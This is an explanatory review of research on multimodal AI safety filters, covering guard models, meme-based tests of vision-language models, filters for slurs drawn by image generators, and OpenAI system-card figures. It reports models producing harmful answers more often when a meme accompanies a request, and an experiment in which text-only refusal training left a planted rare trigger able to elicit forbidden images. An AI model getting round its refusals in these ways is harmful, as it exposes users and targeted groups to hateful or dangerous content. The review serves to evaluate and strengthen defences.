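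Speed matters too, because an input filter can delay every answer. When handling one request at a time, Nemotron took 76 milliseconds to judge a prompt with an image and Llama Guard 4 took 118, delays that few users would notice.

### Prompts that are harmful only in combination

The hardest prompts for a guard model combine an image and a text that are harmless separately but harmful together. Cui and colleagues built a dataset of 2,100 such pairs, half resembling social media posts and half resembling prompts to an AI model. They took 626 pairs from earlier datasets and created the rest. For each new pair, GPT-4o split a harmful situation into a text and a picture description, each harmless alone, and an image generator drew the picture. GPT-4o and human annotators then checked that the harm appeared only in the combination.

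Cui and colleagues used part of this dataset to train ShieldVLM, a guard model based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. ShieldVLM analyzes the text and the image separately, infers what they mean together, and compares the result with a policy before classifying the input. The test had 210 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. The counts in the table were calculated from the published accuracy and F1 scores.

| Model | Accuracy | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
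|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 52.1% | 9 of 210 | 0 of 210 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.7% | 68 of 210 | 2 of 210 |
| ShieldVLM | 91.2% | 176 of 210 | 3 of 210 |

Llama Guard 3 Vision caught only 4% of these prompts, compared with 62% in Meta's own test. It seems to have relied on an obvious sign of harm in either the text or the image, which these prompts lack.

ShieldVLM's score is probably too high, because the harmful prompts in its training and test sets came from the same dataset. The harmless training prompts came from a different collection, so the model may have learned to tell the two collections apart. Cui and colleagues found some evidence of such a shortcut. A version trained to give only a verdict, without reasoning, averaged 84.2% accuracy on the new dataset, almost the same as the 85.0% with reasoning. On more openly harmful examples from other datasets, removing the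 reasoning lowered accuracy from 89.2% to 83.7%. The researchers suspect that the version without reasoning had learned superficial patterns.

This dataset tests how well a guard model judges content rather than how well it reads text in images. In most of the pairs, the words are in the user's message and the picture shows a scene or an object. A guard model could do well on the dataset and still fail if someone put the same words inside the picture.

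### GuardReasoner-Omni

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardReasoner-Omni*, report much higher scores with a guard model that covers text, images, video and audio. They trained it on 181,000 examples with written reasoning, most of which came from larger models. They then trained it further on examples that it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, using this reward:

reward = format × (accuracy − length penalty)

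The format term is 1 if the answer has the required structure and 0 otherwise. The accuracy term gives half a point each for the correct verdict on the prompt and on the response. The length penalty applies only when both verdicts are right, so the model learns to keep its reasoning short without stopping too early on difficult cases. The penalty reduced the larger version's average output from 280 tokens (words or parts of words) to 177, and accuracy stayed about the same.

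| Model | F1, prompts with images | F1, responses to prompts with images |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | 92.4% | 70.6% |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B, an earlier model | 76.1% | 63.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 38.8% | 42.7% |

The 92.4% average is weak evidence of how the model would do on unfamiliar prompts, because four of the five test sets come from the same collections as some of the training data. Three of the five consist of images without any request, and Meta says Llama Guard 4 was not designed to judge images alone. This probably explains much of the gap between the two models.

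GuardReasoner-Omni did better on prompts than on responses, while Llama Guard 3 Vision did better on responses. The image-only tests may explain the difference, because an image without a request has no ambiguous "this" for the model to interpret. A high score on such a test is stronger evidence that a model could moderate posts than that it could judge what a user wants.

### MemeSafetyBench: how models respond to memes

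When an input filter misses a harmful prompt, the result depends on how the AI model responds. In *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) tested models' responses with MemeSafetyBench, a set of 50,430 pairs of memes and instructions. The instruction is harmful in 46,599 pairs and harmless in the other 3,831.

The memes are real and come from earlier public datasets, including MAMI. GPT-4o mini sorted them by type of harm and picked out keywords. GPT-4o then wrote instructions on related topics, such as a request for a fake news story or a scam email, and checked that each instruction matched its intended task.

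Lee and colleagues gave each instruction to 14 open VLMs in three ways: alone, with its meme, and with its meme after the model had described the picture. A guard model, WildGuard, classified each answer as harmful or not. For five of the models, the table shows the share of harmful instructions that led to a harmful answer.

| Model | Instruction alone | With meme | With meme, after describing it |
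|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 31.1% | 75.4% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 18.1% | 50.9% | 31.2% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 8.8% | 30.1% | 22.1% |
| InternVL2.5 38B | 6.9% | 16.3% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 8.7% |

Adding the meme to the text increased harmful answers in all 14 models, from an average of 24% to 46%. Larger models were generally safer, but the meme made them less safe too. Describing the meme first reduced harmful answers in 13 of the 14 models, but the rate usually stayed higher than without a meme.

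Harmful answers did not always complete the user's task. When the prompt included a meme, Qwen2.5-VL 7B gave harmful answers to 51% of the instructions but completed only 30% of the tasks. The models refused no more than 3% of the harmless instructions in any setting, so memes rarely made them too cautious.

The researchers also argue that memes are more dangerous than the artificial images in earlier tests. They compared the two on 514 instructions with five models:

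| Image | Refused | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | 31.6% |
| Harmful text as an image | 39.7% | 48.3% |
| AI-generated picture | 33.2% | 51.2% |
| AI-generated picture with text | 31.3% | 54.2% |
| Meme | 26.3% | 59.0% |

Most of the increase came from adding any image at all. Memes added another 5 to 11 points, perhaps partly because GPT-4o had written each instruction to fit its meme, while the researchers chose the other images at random from a matching category. When the models described the image first, memes and generated pictures with text led to harmful answers at nearly the same rate (47.0% and 46.5%).

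Lee and colleagues did not test unrelated photographs or memes with the words removed, so the experiment does not show whether the words in the memes mattered. The models might have learned to refuse harmful text better when it comes without an image. The benchmark also covers mainly English-language memes, and AI models wrote all the instructions, which may differ from what real users ask.

MemeSafetyBench seems to pair harmless instructions only with harmless memes. If so, it does not cover the user who sends a hateful meme and asks what it means, and a model that refused every such question would lose no points. A better test, based on the idea of the benign confounder, would pair each hateful meme with a request to explain it and a request to make more like it, and a model would have to get both right. Researchers could also give models the same harmful sentence as typed text and inside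 an image, to measure how much protection is lost when the words are in an image.

### Tests of frontier models

Lee and colleagues tested only open models from 2025 or earlier, and the most capable models in use today are probably much safer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a related test of how often the model responded safely to disallowed requests that combine text and images. GPT-6 Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It did slightly worse on hate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

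This test is not directly comparable to MemeSafetyBench. OpenAI does not say whether the images include memes or how many contain words, and the test does not compare the same request with and without its image. According to the system card, OpenAI runs its safety evaluations without the finished product's safeguards, so the result describes the model and not its input filter. The test also covers only disallowed requests, so it cannot measure false alarms on harmless screenshots or documents.

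Outside researchers also test frontier models with images. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) evaluates seven models on text, text with images, and image generation, and includes adversarial and multilingual tests.

A company could also use a frontier model as the filter. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (2026) tested how well eight such models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, find violations of written rules in images from food safety, construction safety, platform content and advertising. Google's Gemini models had the highest recall in all four areas. The other models were competitive on construction safety but found substantially fewer of the violations in platform content. One likely reason is that a missing hard hat is visible, whereas a content violation often depends on what the words and the picture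 mean together.

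## How do output filters catch harmful words that a model draws?

An output filter for an image generator has to read and judge the words the model has drawn. OCR followed by a text filter catches most clearly drawn slurs, but it misses some misspelled slurs that people can still read, and it does not check the rest of the picture. OpenAI says its combined checks catch about 88% to 96% of rule-breaking images in its own tests, but it gives no separate figure for images with words.

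### Why the problem is recent

Early image generators spelled words badly. Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, asked models to draw particular words, read the results with OCR and calculated F1 from the characters that matched. On harmless words, the early model Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 33%, while Stable Diffusion 3 scored 90%. Newer models draw much more legible words because they have better text encoders, the networks that turn a prompt into numbers.

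OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (March 2025) said the company's new image generator could reliably put text into images. The next major versions could draw dense text, and Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text* reported progress in non-Latin scripts. People now create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

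### Where a company can intervene

A company can act at three points:

1. Before the model draws anything, a filter can check the prompt. The company can then refuse the request or have a language model rewrite it.
2. The company can change the model itself so that it refuses to draw certain words or draws something else.
3. After the model has finished, a filter can check the image. It might use OCR and a text filter, a classifier for pictures, or a guard model that also receives the prompt.

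Checks on the prompt and the finished image work when the company runs the model on its own servers, but anyone who downloads an open model can run it without these checks. Kumar and colleagues therefore focused on changing the model itself, although someone with a copy could retrain it to undo the change.

### ToxicBench: the same words typed and drawn

Kumar and colleagues built a test called ToxicBench. They started with 2,954 offensive English terms from two public lists and kept the 437 that Detoxify, an open-source text classifier, scored above 0.9. They wrote 218 prompt templates to hold these words, including one that asks for a little panda holding a sign. The test set puts 100 of the words into every template, which makes 21,800 prompts. The other 337 words are for training.

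The researchers tested only words that Detoxify flagged when typed, so its 100% detection rate on typed words is a baseline for comparison, not a measure of how well it detects typed slurs. This selection removed 85% of the words on the original lists, probably including some offensive words that Detoxify does not recognize.

The researchers then had five models draw the words and tried three filters on the images. The first used OCR to extract the words and Detoxify to classify them. The other two, the Stable Diffusion safety filter and a detector called MultiHeaded, are designed to detect harmful scenes such as violence or nudity. The table gives the share of images that each filter flagged.

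| Image generator | OCR and Detoxify | Stable Diffusion filter | MultiHeaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 90.8% | 46.5% | 16.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 76.4% | 33.2% | 14.0% |
| Infinity | 64.8% | 31.2% | 9.7% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 60.6% | 34.3% | 6.4% |
| SDXL | 49.7% | 27.5% | 6.6% |

Filters that read the words worked far better than filters that looked for a harmful scene. The Stable Diffusion filter still flagged almost half of FLUX's images. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to CLIP, the model inside the filter. CLIP links pictures with text, so it responds to some written words even though nobody trained the filter to read.

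This comparison includes no harmless images, so it does not show how many false alarms each filter would raise.

### Failed drawing or failed reading?

Small spelling mistakes cause many of the misses. When a generator drops or doubles a letter in a slur, Detoxify no longer recognizes the word, although a person does. Kumar and colleagues show images from Stable Diffusion 3 in which the extracted text scored below 0.1 for toxicity but the insult was still obvious. Image generators can get past filters by accident in the same way that spammers once did by deliberately distorting their lettering.

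ToxicBench counts an image as a miss in three quite different situations:

- The model drew the word so badly that nobody could read it.
- The model misspelled the word, people could still recognize it, and Detoxify could not.
- The model drew the word correctly and the OCR software misread it.

An unreadable word does no harm, so the filter should let it through. Kumar and colleagues do not report how often the generators drew unreadable words and how often the OCR software failed to read legible ones. The OCR software and text filter were the same for every generator, so the 41-point gap between FLUX and SDXL must come from how the two models drew the words.

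The filter's true recall on SDXL's images could be much higher than the figure in the table. Suppose SDXL draws 100 images and the filter flags 50. If 30 of the other 50 are unreadable, only 70 images are harmful and recall is 50 out of 70, or 71%. If all the flagged images contain offensive words, recall could be anywhere from about 50% to 100%, depending on how many of the missed words people can read. For FLUX the range is only 91% to 100%, so its result is a much better guide to how such a filter would do with current generators, which also spell well.

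People could type out any words they can read in a random sample of images. Running Detoxify on these transcripts would show which misses came from OCR errors and which came from misspellings. About 400 images per generator would be enough to estimate the share of images with unreadable text to within 5 percentage points.

Failed drawings have the opposite effect when researchers test the generator instead of the filter. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared two diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, with five newer models that combine language and image generation. The newer models produced more unsafe images, partly because they understood the prompts better. On 50 complicated unsafe prompts, one diffusion model produced damaged images 80% of the time, compared with 4.5% for the worst of the newer models. Harmless versions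 of the prompts led to similar rates, so the offensive words were not the main cause of the damage.

Leng and colleagues' automatic classifier labeled 99.4% of the damaged images from unsafe prompts as safe, which made the diffusion models look safer than they would if they could follow the prompts. But some of these images may have been harmful, because the researchers also counted an image as damaged if it only displayed the words of the prompt, and those words were often offensive. The classifier appears to be OpenAI's moderation service, which does not check images for hate and so could have labeled an image of a legible slur as safe.

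### Words that are harmful only in some pictures

"Yellow fever" means a disease on a hospital poster, but next to people of a particular ethnic group, it can refer to a sexual preference for them. Kumar and colleagues found that none of the text filters they tried flagged the phrase.

A filter that checks only the typed prompt may miss the problem, especially if the user does not describe the people in the picture. Running OCR and a text filter on the finished image fails as it would on the skunk meme, because the filter checks only the words. Blocking the phrase everywhere would stop people from making posters about the disease.

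ToxicBench contains only words that Detoxify rated as highly toxic, so it leaves out most words whose meaning depends on the picture. The 90.8% for FLUX therefore applies only to the kind of word that a text filter handles best.

### Retraining the text encoder

A diffusion model relies on its text encoder to know what to draw. If the encoder represented a slur in the same way as a harmless phrase, the model should draw the harmless phrase. Kumar and colleagues tried this with Stable Diffusion 3. They asked GPT-4 for a similar but harmless replacement for each offensive training word, such as "stuff bag" for "scumbag", and retrained the encoder with this loss:

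loss = cosine loss(new encoder(offensive prompt), original encoder(harmless prompt))

The loss falls as the two outputs point in more similar directions. The original encoder stays fixed, so it provides a stable target. The researchers retrained both of Stable Diffusion 3's CLIP text encoders and tested the result on offensive words that were not in the training data.

The table compares their method with two earlier methods adapted to the same image generator. AURA weakens the parts of a network that are most active when it produces toxic content. Safe-CLIP retrains the encoder using pairs of unsafe and safe examples. F1 again compares the requested word with the characters that OCR found. "Added errors" is how many more single-letter changes are needed to turn the closest piece of drawn text into the requested word. A good method would damage offensive words without affecting harmless ones.

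| Method | F1, harmless words | F1, offensive words | Added errors, harmless words | Added errors, offensive words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURA | 90.0% → 57.7% | 92.6% → 55.7% | 2.20 | 2.56 |
| Safe-CLIP | 90.0% → 65.8% | 93.0% → 60.1% | 2.75 | 2.77 |
| Kumar and colleagues | 90.0% → 60.0% | 92.6% → 69.1% | 0.75 | 2.05 |

Kumar and colleagues say that their method affects offensive text more than twice as much as harmless text. This is true when the effect is measured by added errors, a measure they designed. By F1, however, harmless words lost 30 points and offensive words lost about 23. Both older methods did more damage to offensive words.

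The two measures disagree partly because extra characters in the picture lower F1 but do not affect the count of added errors. Ignoring extra characters makes sense for a slur, which is still offensive when other words surround it. But someone who asks for a shop sign does not want stray letters on it, so the fall in F1 is a real drawback. Several of the changes in the published table also do not match the before and after values, which is another reason not to rely on small differences.

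An offensive word may also still be recognizable with two added errors. The researchers show one highly offensive phrase that was still easy to read after retraining, and a harmless word, "alley", that the model now misspelled. Their loss has no term that directly protects ordinary prompts, which may be why harmless text got so much worse.

### A refusal learned in text may not cover images

The retraining method does not directly apply to newer generators that do not rely on a CLIP text encoder. OpenAI (2025) describes GPT-4o's image generator as part of the model inside ChatGPT, unlike OpenAI's earlier diffusion model, DALL·E. Teaching such a model to refuse harmful requests in text might seem to stop it from drawing the same content as well.

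In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine well-known film posters from memory and, separately, to describe them in writing. The model got about 6% of the required details wrong in the drawings, compared with 45% in the descriptions. The researchers call a model's inability to put into words what it can draw "modal aphasia."

They then tested what this could mean for safety, using the open model Janus-Pro and pictures of feet as a stand-in for harmful content. First, they taught the model to draw feet when it received a rare expression. Next, they trained it to refuse requests for feet, including deliberately misspelled ones, and to accept ordinary requests. The second stage used only text and never mentioned the rare expression, to simulate a developer who did not know about it.

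The model refused 89% of requests that used the usual word but only 24% of those that used the rare expression. It accepted all the ordinary requests. It could still draw feet when the researchers made it start an image without replying in text first, so the refusal training had changed how it answered requests without removing its ability to draw the forbidden content.

These percentages are averages over three training runs, and Aerni and colleagues report large differences between them. They also planted the association themselves, so the experiment shows that such a gap can exist but doesn't measure how common it is. Another explanation is that the model learned to refuse particular words. A text-only model might also fail to refuse an unfamiliar code, as in the tests of coded misinformation described earlier. The experiment included no comparison that would distinguish between these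 explanations.

Either way, a developer cannot assume that a model that refuses one request for an image will refuse every other request for the same image. A check on the finished image can recognize the forbidden content however the user asked for it. The experiment did not involve drawn words, but a similar one could test whether a model that refuses to type a slur also refuses to draw it on a sign.

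### Harmless things that are harmful together

*When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether filters detect images in which two harmless things together suggest something harmful, such as a syringe and white powder, which can suggest drug use. The images combine objects and people, not words, but the phrase "yellow fever" raises the same difficulty because its meaning depends on what else is in the picture.

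The researchers tested eight filters on harmful combinations drawn by FLUX.1 and on safe generated images. The false positive rates below were calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Filter | What it checks | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T and Q16 together | Prompt and image | 92.1% | About 35% |
| NSFW-T | Prompt | 83.1% | About 35% |
| Q16 | Image | 52.9% | About 1% |
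| LLaVA-Guard | Image | 46.9% | About 1% |
| PerspectiveVision | Image | 24.7% | About 1% |
| MultiHeaded | Image | 21.5% | Below 1% |
| nsfw-I | Image | 0.6% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion filter | Image | 0.0% | 0% |

The prompt filter, NSFW-T, had the highest recall of any single filter, but it also flagged about a third of the harmless examples, so a company could hardly use it to block requests automatically. Even the best image-only filter missed almost half the harmful combinations. The Stable Diffusion filter missed all of them, although it had flagged 46.5% of FLUX's images with offensive words in ToxicBench. The combinations are harder to catch because, unlike a slur, they contain nothing that a filter can recognize as harmful by itself.

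Training on harmful combinations helped. Zhang and colleagues retrained two of the filters, then tested them on new combinations and on combinations from the training data shown in different images.

| Filter | Recall before training | Recall on familiar combinations | Recall on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHeaded | 21.5% | 90.6% | 68.3% |
| PerspectiveVision | 24.7% | 84.9% | 69.9% |

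Recall on new pairs was 15 to 22 points lower than on familiar ones, so the filters had partly memorized particular pairs. They had also learned something more general, since they still did far better on new pairs than before training. The dataset has only 51 pairs, and half of them went into training. Training on a wider variety might improve recall on new pairs, but new memes and events will keep creating associations that no training set contains.

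### What OpenAI reports about its own checks

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports how well a prompt check and an image check work separately and together. A system card is a company's public account of a model's risks and safeguards. OpenAI tried to make the generator produce images that broke its rules. An AI grader then judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to determine whether the image was a violation.

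The company tested both an instant mode and a thinking mode, in which the model reasons before it draws:

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Recall of the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Recall of the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Recall of both together | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violations that both checks missed | 27 | 58 |

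Using both checks clearly helps. In instant mode, the image check missed 87 violations, and the prompt check caught 60 of them. Both checks missed the other 27, which is not far above the 20 or so expected if their mistakes were independent. They therefore seem to fail on mostly different images.

The filters' recall dropped from 96.1% to 87.5% in thinking mode, but violations that got through made up less than 1% of all images in both modes. In thinking mode, the model more often turned a harmful request into a safe picture, so the filters had fewer violations to catch, and those that remained were probably harder to recognize. A company that published only the share of safe results would hide the drop in recall.

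OpenAI does not say how many of these images contained words. Recall could be lower for images with words, and the test might not reveal it. If the grader missed a small or misspelled slur, it would not count the image as a violation, so a filter that also missed the slur would not be marked wrong. The grader and the image check are both AI models, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Having people read a sample of the images the grader labeled safe would help find such cases.

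OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, reports results by policy and describes a new check that considers an uploaded image together with the request to edit it. On prompts designed to produce hateful images, the main version of the generator drew a safe image 87.7% of the time, and the safeguards blocked another 11.9% of attempts. In the remaining 0.36%, a user would have seen a hateful image. The 0.36% rate was the same for the smaller version and for Images 2.0. OpenAI does not give the number of hate prompts, but if the whole test was about as large as the earlier one, 0.36% would be only a few images.

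The 2.5 figures do not give the filters' recall, because the system can block a prompt before drawing anything, and some blocked prompts might have led to safe images. Neither system card reports a false positive rate on ordinary requests. At 4 billion images a week, wrongly blocking 1% would affect about 40 million. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* also lists a system card for Images 2.6, which can make animated GIFs. A filter for GIFs has to check more than one frame, since the words can change during the animation.

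OpenAI most explicitly addresses drawn information in its tests for biological risk. For Images 2.0, it tried to elicit infographics that could help a beginner make dangerous substances such as toxins, and a bioweapons expert reviewed the results. The expert judged a few of them accurate enough to possibly help a beginner. OpenAI then wrote a special policy for such images and applied it to all of the generator's inputs and outputs. It tested the filter on 772 images and reported recall and precision comparable to those of its text filters, but did not publish the numbers.

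For Images 2.5, OpenAI adapted tests that it normally gives to language models. The image generator had to write its reasoning and final answer inside a picture, and OpenAI graded only the answer. Neither version of the generator reached the company's "High" risk threshold for biology or cybersecurity, but OpenAI kept the biological safeguards as a precaution. An insult filter like Detoxify would be little use against a dangerous infographic, because technical instructions can be harmful without containing offensive words.
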